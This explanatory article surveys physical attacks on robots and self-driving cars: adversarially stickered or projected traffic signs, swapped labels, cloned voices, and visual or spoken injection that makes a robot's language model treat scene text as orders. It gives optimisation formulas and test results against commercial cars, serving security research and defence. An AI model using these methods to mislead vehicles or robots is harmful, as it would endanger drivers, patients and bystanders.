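# Forged signs, altered labels and cloned voices as attacks on robots and self-driving vehicles

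## What does a robot take from signs, labels and voices?

Robots that work among people depend on information that people leave for one another. A self-driving car looks for stop signs, a warehouse robot reads the label on a box, and a service robot listens for a request. Anyone nearby can print a sign, swap a label or speak, and the robot may act on it.

Research on such fakes began with cars. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a structured survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, dates the earliest to 2017, a paper which argued that the attacks were no cause for worry. In 2018, two other papers described altered physical objects that fooled camera detectors. Robots now use models that handle language, so researchers also study which words a machine will treat as an order.

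Part of the difficulty is that robots use signs meant for people. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots follow visual cues, notes that ordinary signs leave out much that a robot needs to know, such as whether it may handle an object or where a handover should happen, and proposes a separate set of signs for robots.

### From the sensor to the wheels

A robot's perception system turns camera images, sound and other sensor data into a description of its surroundings. The planner uses that description and the robot's task to choose what the robot does next. In *SoK*, a survey of security in robots built on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) write these steps as a series of functions, shown here without the time steps. Perception turns the state of the world s into an observation, o = P(s). The planner uses the task u and the observations to produce a plan, p = G(u,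 o). A policy turns the observations and the plan into an action, a = Π(o, p), and a controller converts the action into motor commands. Signs and labels belong in o, as facts about the world, while an order from an authorised person belongs in u.

A modular robot uses separate programs to read signs, choose a destination and drive. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ReasonNav, which finds rooms in unfamiliar buildings. Its detector finds doors, people and direction signs in the camera image and lists each with its position on the map. When the robot drives up to a sign, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text, reads it. The software groups the words by arrow and converts each arrow into a compass direction. The VLM then receives the list and a picture of the map and chooses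 the landmark to visit next. Ordinary navigation software plots the path and drives. A misleading sign can therefore affect where the robot drives only by changing which landmark the VLM chooses, and an engineer can check the list afterwards to find the entry that misdirected the robot.

A modular car can work with simpler rules. The detector detects a stop sign, and a tracker keeps it on record even if the detector misses it in one frame. The planner then schedules a stop, and the controller brakes.

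The other design uses one model for most of the chain. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, so it covers both the planning and the policy steps in the scheme of Gong and colleagues. It receives the corridor sign as pixels, along with the instruction, and outputs a movement. It may not produce a list entry or a written plan in between. Qwen-RobotNav, a related navigation model, takes instructions in plain language. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a robot dog walked 21.78 metres through an unfamiliar exhibition hall, using furniture, doorways and signs as landmarks.

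Shen and colleagues found in 2022 that industrial driving systems were overwhelmingly modular, because engineers can debug such systems more easily and write safety rules into them. Robot research has since moved towards using a single model instead of separate modules. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 58 attack studies up to August 2026, of which 25 concern vision-language-action models (VLAs). This is a count of papers, so it is weak evidence of which robots hospitals or carmakers buy.

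### A delivery robot in a hospital

Hospitals already use robots as porters. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses Relay Robotics robots to carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. Diligent Robotics (2026), which makes the delivery robot Moxi, reports five years of operation across more than 25 hospitals and advertises that the robot needs no changes to the building.

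A robot with the same job and ReasonNav's abilities would carry medicine from the pharmacy to the wards, read corridor signs and package labels, and take spoken orders. It would use the signs, labels and orders to settle different questions.

A spoken order sets the robot's task. When a pharmacist asks a robot to take a package to Ward 4, software transcribes the request and a language model breaks it into steps. The review *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to take surgical tools to the operating room, which becomes a short program to grab the kit, go to the preparation room and hand it over. If the order is false, the robot carries out the wrong errand even if every later step works perfectly.

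A robot uses labels to identify the objects its task requires. People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation* reports that robots in the pharmacy of the hospital's Tongzhou branch move among shelves with QR codes and more than 1,350 bins with barcodes. If a medicine's label were false, the imagined robot would still drive correctly to Ward 4 but would deliver medicine meant for someone else.

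Robots use corridor signs to choose a route without having to search. A false sign sends the robot down the wrong corridor, but usually this only delays it, because a robot like ReasonNav keeps looking until it has read the right label beside a door. A false room label is worse, since it can end the trip at the wrong door.

A robot that ignored signs and people would avoid some of these attacks, but it would lose useful help with navigation. In two university buildings, ReasonNav found its room in 7 of 12 trials (58.3%), but in only one (8.3%) when it couldn't use signs and spoken directions. In a simulated hospital, it succeeded in 8 of 14 trials (57.1%) with them and 6 (42.9%) without. There were too few trials to establish the size of the benefit, but the results show why designers want robots to use signs and spoken directions. Even with nobody attacking the robot, its detector often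 mistook posters for direction signs or room labels, and wrong information from people made up 13.3% of the causes that Chandaka and colleagues listed for failed trips in the real buildings.

### Three kinds of false input

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is computed to make a model err but that a person would ignore or think harmless. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an image version in which the model assigns the altered picture to a class the attacker chose, while people still recognise the original. A sign altered this way still gives the correct information, and a nurse walking past notices nothing wrong, but the robot misreads it.

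A counterfeit would deceive a nurse as well as a robot. Someone might hang a convincing sign that points the wrong way, move a genuine label to another package, or play a synthetic copy of the pharmacist's voice. The robot reads or hears the message correctly, but the message is false, so better perception does not help. The robot needs provenance, which means evidence of who produced the sign, label or command.

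In an injection attack, the robot also reads or hears correctly, but it obeys something it should have treated only as information. Text on a wall belongs in o, but the planner handles it as though it had arrived in u. A person who read the same text would probably find it odd and ignore it. Visual injection uses text or symbols in the scene. Speech injection uses sound that the robot transcribes and treats as an instruction, although no authorised person gave it.

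Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish corrupted sensor signals from scene content that the robot reads correctly but gives too much authority. They call for sturdier perception to defend against the first, and control over which sources may change the task to defend against the second. Their second category covers signs and labels generally, so it does not separate a false statement from an unauthorised order. The hospital has reason to separate them, because a rule that no wall text may ever change the robot's task would stop a visual injection but would not protect against an arrow that points the wrong way.

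| Channel | Perturbation: deceives only the machine | Counterfeit: would deceive a person too | Injection: read correctly, wrongly obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor sign | Staff see a normal sign; the robot misses or misreads it | A false direction sign misleads staff and robot alike | The robot takes text in the corridor for a new task |
| Package label | A nurse reads the right ward; the robot reads another | A genuine label on the wrong package | The robot takes extra text on the label for an instruction |
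| Spoken order | People hear nothing important; the robot transcribes a command | A cloned voice passes for the pharmacist | The robot obeys a bystander or a loudspeaker |

Some attacks belong to two categories at once. A cloned voice that gives an order is both a counterfeit of the speaker and a speech injection, so checking whether the voice matches an enrolled person addresses only part of the problem.

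Researchers have studied some kinds of attack more than others. Of the 58 attack studies, 29 involve corrupted sensor signals, 10 involve content in the scene that the system reads correctly, and 15 involve the channel for typed or spoken user instructions. A study can count in more than one group.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model states what an attacker can know and do. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. NIST regards white-box tests as a way to examine the worst case and black-box attacks as the most practical.

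The gap between white-box and black-box attacks is smaller than it sounds, because an attacker can compute a perturbation on a model he owns and then try it on one he has never seen. A hospital visitor, for example, has only black-box access to the hospital's robot. But if the robot's perception relies on a model that anyone can download, the visitor could study that part at home.

The same attack can be classed as white-box or black-box, depending on whether the label refers to the attacker's knowledge of the image model or of the vehicle's whole system. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, classes two well-known methods for altering stop signs, Robust Physical Perturbations and ShapeShifter, as white-box because both use the internals of the image model. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*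 (2024) classes nearly every attack it reviews as black-box because the attackers had no prior knowledge of the vehicle's whole system. The taxonomy concludes that manufacturers should not rely on secrecy for protection.

The attacks also require different kinds of physical access. An attacker needs a minute alone in a corridor to hang a sign, but a spoken order only has to reach the microphone.

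### What counts as success

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that a detector wrongly flags.

In an invented example, testers alter 50 corridor signs, and a hospital robot takes the wrong corridor at 20 of them. If success means a wrong turn, the attack success rate is 40%. The testers then add a detector that catches 45 of the 50 altered signs and has a false alarm rate of 2%. If the robot reads 1,000 genuine signs a day, the detector raises 20 false alarms. On a day when the robot also passes one altered sign, about 20 of the 21 alarms are false. With so many false alarms, staff may well switch the detector off. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about attack success rates, noting that a robot that always refuses to move would score near zero but have no practical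 value.

To interpret an attack's success rate, readers also need to know which stage of the driving system was tested. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed altered stop signs at full size, filmed them from an approaching driver's viewpoint and ran the video through four detectors. The most effective combination, the Robust Physical Perturbations attack on the YOLOv2 detector, had a success rate of 71.2%, with success defined as the detector missing the sign in a video frame. They then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller, and drove it ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The car never crossed the stop line under any of the attacks.

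Part of the explanation is that the 71.2% is an average miss rate over nine distance bands, from 45 metres down to 4. The average for the unaltered sign, calculated from the published detection rates, is 66.4%, because YOLOv2 detected no stop sign of any sort beyond 20 metres in benign conditions. The alteration therefore added about five percentage points. An attack's success rate can badly mislead if it is reported without the matching figure for a genuine sign.

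The tracker explains the rest. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Another detector, YOLOv3, still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker had recorded the sign before the car had to brake. Shen and colleagues had seen the same effect in a simulator. The ShapeShifter attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but the car overran the line only at 10 miles per hour and not at speeds of 15 to 30.

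The early attacks failed because their designers targeted only the detector, so their failure doesn't mean the cars are safe. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the behaviour of the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

Harm is measured separately from model and system failures. A car that overruns a stop line on an empty road breaks a rule but hurts nobody, so Shen and colleagues' test platform treats collisions and traffic violations as separate results. In the hospital, the model fails when it misreads a label, and the system fails when the package reaches the wrong ward. A patient is harmed only if someone then gives him the medicine, and a nurse can prevent that by checking the package against the prescription.

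An attack often loses its effect before the robot acts, but not always. Liu and colleagues note that many attacks on language models produce dangerous text but then fail because the robot cannot reach the object or lacks the skill. They recommend separate success rates for the plan and for the final state of the world. They also note that in vision-language-action models (VLAs), a small error in one movement changes what the camera sees next, which distorts the next movement, so the deviation can grow with every step.

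## How can a few stickers change what a sign detector sees?

The altered stop signs described so far exploit a weakness that researchers first found in image classifiers. A classifier scores every label on its list for a given picture and outputs the label with the highest score. It receives a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, so every possible picture of that size is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where two labels score equally. The classifier labels pictures on one side "stop" and those on the other, say, "speed limit".

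### Why a small change is enough, and why it rarely lasts

As a simplified example, suppose a detector represents a picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 and scores "stop" 2 points above "speed limit". Changing any one number by 0.01 moves this lead by 0.001. If dirt on the sign changes each number by 0.01, more or less at random, most of the effects cancel out and the lead typically moves by about 0.06. An attacker who knows whether raising or lowering each number reduces the lead can change all 3,072 numbers accordingly, by 0.01 each. The lead then falls by 3.07 points, which is enough to change the label.

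Real networks are less regular than this, but an attacker who has the model can calculate the harmful directions. The loss, J, measures how far the classifier's output is from a given label, and its gradient gives the direction in which changing each number in the picture increases J. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes the fast gradient sign method as one of the first and simplest white-box attacks. The method takes one small step of size ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J). Later methods take many steps.

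The regions of image space where a classifier gives wrong labels must be small, or it would do badly on ordinary pictures. Yet a computer search can find such a region close to almost any picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, suggest imagining these regions as bubbles or tubes running through the space.

A sign in the street is harder to attack than a single picture because its image changes in every frame as the camera approaches. At four times the distance, the sign covers a sixteenth as many pixels and the pattern's fine detail blurs together. A change of angle squeezes the pattern, and sunlight shifts its colours. Printing and photographing the pattern add further errors. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* that patterns from several standard digital attacks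 often stop working after minor transformations.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), to find one pattern that works across many views. They began with the problem for a single picture x. The attacker wants a change δ that makes the classifier f output a chosen wrong label w, and searches for the δ that minimises

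λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), w)

The loss is now measured against the wrong label, so it is small when the attack works. For a physical sign, the quantity to minimise becomes

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), w)

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the picture. Multiplying δ by M removes the change wherever the mask is zero. An attacker can alter a sign but not the trees behind it, so the mask confines the pattern to the sign's surface. It can also confine the pattern to shapes that passers-by would take for graffiti.

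The first term is the size penalty. The norm ‖M·δ‖ measures the total change, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts. A larger λ produces a fainter pattern, which usually fools the model less often. A pattern can also be too faint for a camera to record. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on a later attack, notes that physical attacks often need larger changes than digital ones because of distortion and changing light.

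The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The algorithm multiplies together each colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products for the whole pattern. If a colour matches a printable one, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty.

The last term makes the pattern robust. The pictures xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, as well as copies cropped, brightened or warped by computer. The function Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in each picture. Because the algorithm averages the loss over all the pictures, a pattern that works in only one of them scores badly. An alternative method, Expectation over Transformation, averages only over simulated changes, which Eykholt and colleagues argued could miss physical effects.

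They tested RP2 on two small classifiers of their own, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for mostly German ones. In the laboratory, they photographed each sign from 15 positions that varied in distance and angle. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. A poster that covered the whole stop sign succeeded against LISA-CNN from all 15 positions. One sticker design succeeded from 10 positions and another from all 15, though sometimes by a small margin. From one position, "speed limit" scored 0.37 and "stop" scored 0.31. Against GTSRB-CNN, stickers succeeded from 12 of the 15 positions.

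For the drive-by tests, the researchers filmed from a car at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. Against LISA-CNN, the poster succeeded in 100% of these frames and the stickers in 84.8%. Stickers succeeded in 87.5% of frames against GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN classified the unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame, so the alterations caused its errors.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a stop sign or knocking it over takes less effort and expertise than designing stickers to fool a detector, and that cars must cope with missing signs anyway because wind can blow them down. That is a good reason not to treat stickers as a unique danger. But people notice a fallen sign and may report it, while a stickered sign they can still read may stay in place longer.

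### The objection that detectors were not fooled

In these tests the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. A car's detector must instead search the whole scene, draw a box around each object and label it. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the published pictures and videos of RP2 signs through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as genuine ones.

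Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why the cropped test was a poor substitute for testing a detector. Cropping tightly and resizing makes a distant sign look much like a near one, which removes most of the variation that the pattern was supposed to work despite. The classifiers also used tiny pictures, so fewer pixels have to change to fool them. A detector places its boxes inaccurately, so the pattern shifts within the box. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings as evidence.

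Eykholt and colleagues found some evidence that cropping matters. When they replaced the careful crops with looser, partly random ones, one sticker design produced the chosen wrong label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, compared with 100% and 80% in the laboratory test. But LISA-CNN still gave some wrong label 90% of the time, and GTSRB-CNN 100%.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. Their own group soon presented one in a follow-up, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). According to Pavlitska and colleagues, its pattern fooled Faster R-CNN and also worked on a version of YOLO, but the changes to the sign had to be large and visible.

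Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted RP2 to attack YOLOv2. This detector divides the picture into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, which gives it 1,805 chances to detect a stop sign. The attack therefore minimized the highest stop-sign probability in any box, because once that falls below the detection threshold, all the others are below it too. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random while computing the pattern, because their first patterns failed when the sign changed position in the picture.

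The researchers used YOLOv2 to compute the patterns and also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute them. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector missed the altered stop sign, filmed from up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) away.

| Alteration and setting | YOLOv2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
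| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly, using only simulated changes of view. They drove slowly across a car park towards an altered stop sign with a genuine one beside it. In one video of 405 frames, the detector found the genuine sign every time. It labelled the altered sign a stop sign in one frame and a person in 190, and detected nothing there in the other 214. The genuine sign was a control in the same light and at the same distance, so this is strong evidence that detectors are not naturally safe.

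The indoor tests also showed that fainter patterns fooled the detector less often. The stronger version of the "person" pattern produced that label in 87% of photographs, and the fainter version in only 13%. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that people would probably notice the strong alterations, although they would still recognise a stop sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) observes that any pattern added to a traffic sign stands out because signs are plain and uniform.

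### Hiding a sign and making one appear

A hiding attack alters a real sign so that the detector misses it. An appearing attack uses an object or image to make the detector find a sign that isn't there. Jia and colleagues add two attacks in which the detector finds the sign but misreads it, either as anything else or as one particular sign. The original RP2 experiments are of this last type.

Hiding attacks tend to work better from far away, and appearing attacks from close up. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) filmed both at distances of up to 25 metres and counted the frames in which the YOLOv3 detector made the intended error. The hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in 70% between 10 and 15. It also succeeded more often from an angle of 60 degrees (83%) than from straight ahead (60%). The appearing attack succeeded in over 98%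 of frames between 5 and 10 metres on a cloudy day, and generally weakened with distance.

A detector has less evidence when an object is far away or at an angle, so it is more likely to miss a real sign and less likely to detect a false one. Hiding attacks may therefore succeed at long range partly because detectors already struggle with small signs, as in the YOLOv2 test described earlier. The evidence that angle helps hiding attacks is more convincing, because Zhao and colleagues found that YOLOv3 detected a genuine sign almost as well from the side as from the front.

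Because of the tracker, a hiding attack must keep working as the car approaches. An appearing attack may need only a few frames, and some cars on sale keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that the object used in an appearing attack look ordinary in its surroundings and that people not mistake it for the target sign. In a user study, 21% of participants saw the paper's generated images as the real sign, compared with 68% for a rival method whose images included the word "STOP". An image that most people read as a stop sign is closer to a counterfeit than to an adversarial perturbation, so a high success rate against a detector would reveal little about weaknesses specific to machines.

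### Why attacks transfer only partly

A black-box attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate model and relies on it transferring to the target. Models trained on similar pictures probably use some of the same features, so one pattern can mislead several of them. But the pattern also exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other models may not share.

In the table above, the stickers hid the stop sign from YOLOv2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames but from Faster R-CNN in only 18.9%. Even the 18.9% may overstate the attack's effect, because the Faster R-CNN program reported only detections with at least 80% confidence, which makes it more likely to miss a sign.

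Chen and colleagues tried their patterns on eight detectors, using 15 photographs of each altered sign. The pattern designed to produce any wrong label failed almost completely, with six of the eight detectors still finding a stop sign in all 15 photographs. The "person" pattern hid the stop sign from one detector in 14 photographs and from another in none. The researchers suspected that refining a pattern over many steps fits it too closely to the surrogate.

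Zhao and colleagues had more success by averaging over more varied views and backgrounds, but their results were still uneven. Indoors, a hiding pattern computed on YOLOv3 succeeded in 21% to 71.6% of frames, depending on which other detector received the video. For the appearing attack, the range was 0% to 51.8%. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the paper names both the model used to compute the pattern and the model attacked.

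The basic detector results are reproducible. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three attacks with the original surrogate models and distances. The detector version of RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% as published), Zhao and colleagues' attack 84.5% (60.5% as published), and Jia and colleagues' attack 98.7% (98.8% as published). Because the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as published or better, copying errors are unlikely to explain why the same patterns transferred far less well to cars on sale.

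### Shadow, light and reflection

Some newer attacks use shadow or light instead of attaching a printed pattern to the sign. In a shadow attack, a computer searches for a shadow that makes the model misread the sign. In a natural-light attack, it searches in a similar way for bright areas that imitate sunlight, headlights or reflections. Both can be black-box attacks, because the search needs only the model's outputs. A shadow has far fewer adjustable features than a printed pattern, which probably keeps the search manageable.

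These attacks disturb the model in different ways. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) used heat maps to show which parts of a speed-limit sign most influenced a classifier. With the genuine sign, most of the influence came from a digit. A laser beam shifted the influence to irrelevant areas, and a simulated reflection shifted it to the reflection's edges. A shadow left most of it on the right area but added misleading cues along its border. The paper's own attack, which imitates natural damage, made the classifier misread the sign even though the influence stayed on the meaningful parts.

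*Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for one sticker pattern that works on many signs, so that an attacker would not have to calculate a new one for each sign.

Much of this work still tests classifiers on cropped signs. Pavlitska and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks on classifiers outnumbered attacks on detectors. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses shadow, natural-light and RP2 attacks to test recent classifiers, including transformers, a newer type of network. It uses the same two collections of sign pictures as the original RP2 study. Many of the newest results are therefore still open to the objection Lu and colleagues made in 2017, that fooling a classifier with a cropped sign does not show that a detector would miss the sign in a full scene.

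Infrared attacks use light that some cameras record but people cannot see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested a spinning display that produces near-infrared shapes and found that it made sign classifiers give wrong labels. The attack also transferred well to other models. It works only if infrared light reaches the camera's sensor, and it gives the attacker little control over colour. A visible-light version removes both limits, but people can see it.

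## Do altered, forged and projected signs fool cars on sale?

Carmakers keep their sign-recognition software secret, so outsiders usually test a car by putting up a sign, driving past it and recording what the car displays or does. These tests are closer to real driving than the detector tests described so far, but outsiders learn much less from them about why an attack works or fails. The car probably has a different camera and detector from the ones used to compute the attack, and it may check or remember a sign before acting on it.

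### Early demonstrations

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, an automotive supplier, reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They computed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, used a second classifier to find the ones most likely to fool other systems too, and printed a small selection. On a test track in Israel's Negev desert, they drove an unnamed car past the signs at 30 to 70 km/h.

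About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Morgulis and colleagues had already discarded most of their candidates, so 40% is not the success rate for all such signs. The figure also depends on how they defined success. They counted a sign that produced no reaction as a failure, although a hiding attack aims to produce no reaction. They counted it as a success when the recognition system unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They did not name the car or report any response from its maker.

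In 2020 the security company McAfee described a test on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with Mobileye cameras. Stickers that the researchers had developed on a laboratory classifier made a Tesla read a 35 mph limit as 85 mph. The researchers then reduced the alteration to a single strip of tape, and the car still displayed 85. Many people who saw the taped sign did not realise it had been altered.

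These Teslas could also set their cruise control from the speed limit the camera read. When the driver engaged this function near the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee believed that only the first version of the function behaved this way. Fortune (2020) reported the company's view that the weakness was not a serious risk to motorists.

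Tesla and Mobileye thanked McAfee for the research but announced no plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said its newer cameras could handle such signs. McAfee tested a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and failed to fool it, but described this testing as very limited.

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University projected pictures of signs instead of altering real ones. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and display that can be added to an ordinary car. It is a level 0 driving automation system, which means it warns the driver but does not steer or brake. When a drone projected a picture of a speed-limit sign, the device displayed a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30.

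The picture contained no computed pattern. In further tests, the device ignored signs in seven wrong shapes but accepted every sign in the wrong colours. The researchers also projected 21 numbers that they considered unrealistic as speed limits. The device ignored 15, so it was at least partly selective, but it displayed a limit for the other six, showing 60 for 69, for example, and 110 for 180. Nassi and colleagues concluded that invented limits could mislead the system.

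*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to the Tesla Model X. It uses "phantom" for a flat image that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. Tesla's Autopilot braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. In another test, described in *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a television screen that stood in for a digital billboard, and the car stopped in the middle of the road.

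According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye told the researchers that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the device had seen an image of a sign and should accept it. Tesla declined to comment on the early findings because the researchers had switched on experimental stop-sign software for some of their tests. The researchers replied that this had not affected how the car braked for the projected person. WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* reported that Tesla later told them Autopilot was meant only for attentive drivers who were ready to take over.

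These demonstrations showed that some cars could be fooled. But each tested only one or two systems, so they could not establish how common the weakness was.

### A test of four recent models

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the three academic attacks described earlier and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars were four of these five: a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, the researchers did not reveal which four they tested, and they call the cars C1 to C4.

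They tested only hiding attacks, on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. For each type of sign, they ran each of the three attacks against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to produce six patterns. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits; C2 could read both. That made five functions to attack with six patterns each, or 30 combinations.

The researchers drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They did not test whether the cars would brake or change speed.

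| Car and function | Patterns that hid the sign | Still remembered a sign 60 seconds after it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, the RP2 attack computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLOv5, kept C2 from recognizing the stop sign all three times. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run, so the patterns almost certainly caused C2's failures.

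The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to the sign. The published rates also did not reliably indicate which attack would work on a car. RP2 worked on C2 despite having the lowest published rate (18.9%), while Jia and colleagues' attack, which had the highest (89.8%), failed on all four cars, even though its paper had reported success against an unnamed vehicle.

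Three runs are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. A pattern that worked 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of such tests, so some of the 28 may work occasionally. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

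### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory explained part of the low success rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as though the sign were there. In this behavior, called spatial memorization, a car stores a detected sign until it has passed the place where the sign applies. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds of losing sight of it.

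Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack has an 80% probability of success at each. A hiding attack must succeed all five times, because a single detection puts the sign into memory, so it succeeds in 0.8⁵ = 33% of approaches. An appearing attack fails only if all five attempts fail, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of approaches.

Independence is a simplification, because the camera's view changes little from one moment to the next, so a pattern that works once will probably work again a moment later. If all five outcomes always agreed, both kinds of attack would succeed in 80% of approaches. The true figures probably lie between these extremes.

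Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to design two measures that researchers can calculate from ordinary detector tests. The researchers divide the approach into n distance bands and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each band, f₁ to fₙ. The car detects a genuine sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign in memory. It therefore has d/(vt) chances to store the sign, or k = d/(nvt) chances in each band. The measures are

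SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack succeeds over a whole approach, and SysAA does the same for an appearing attack. A hiding attack must succeed at every chance, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so SysAA is never lower than SysHA if the two attacks have the same success rate in every band. A defence therefore has to reveal a hidden sign only once, but it must work every time to defeat an appearing attack.

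A hiding attack can fail because it works poorly in a single distance band. When Wang and colleagues tested RP2 on the same model used to compute its pattern, the pattern hid a stop sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate across all six bands was 56.8%, but the formula gives a SysHA of only about 2% for a car that travels at 30 mph and needs half a second to store a sign. The average SysHA over a range of speeds and storage times was 6.6%.

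The table gives the researchers' new scores for all three hiding attacks. The transfer scores are averages over six models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

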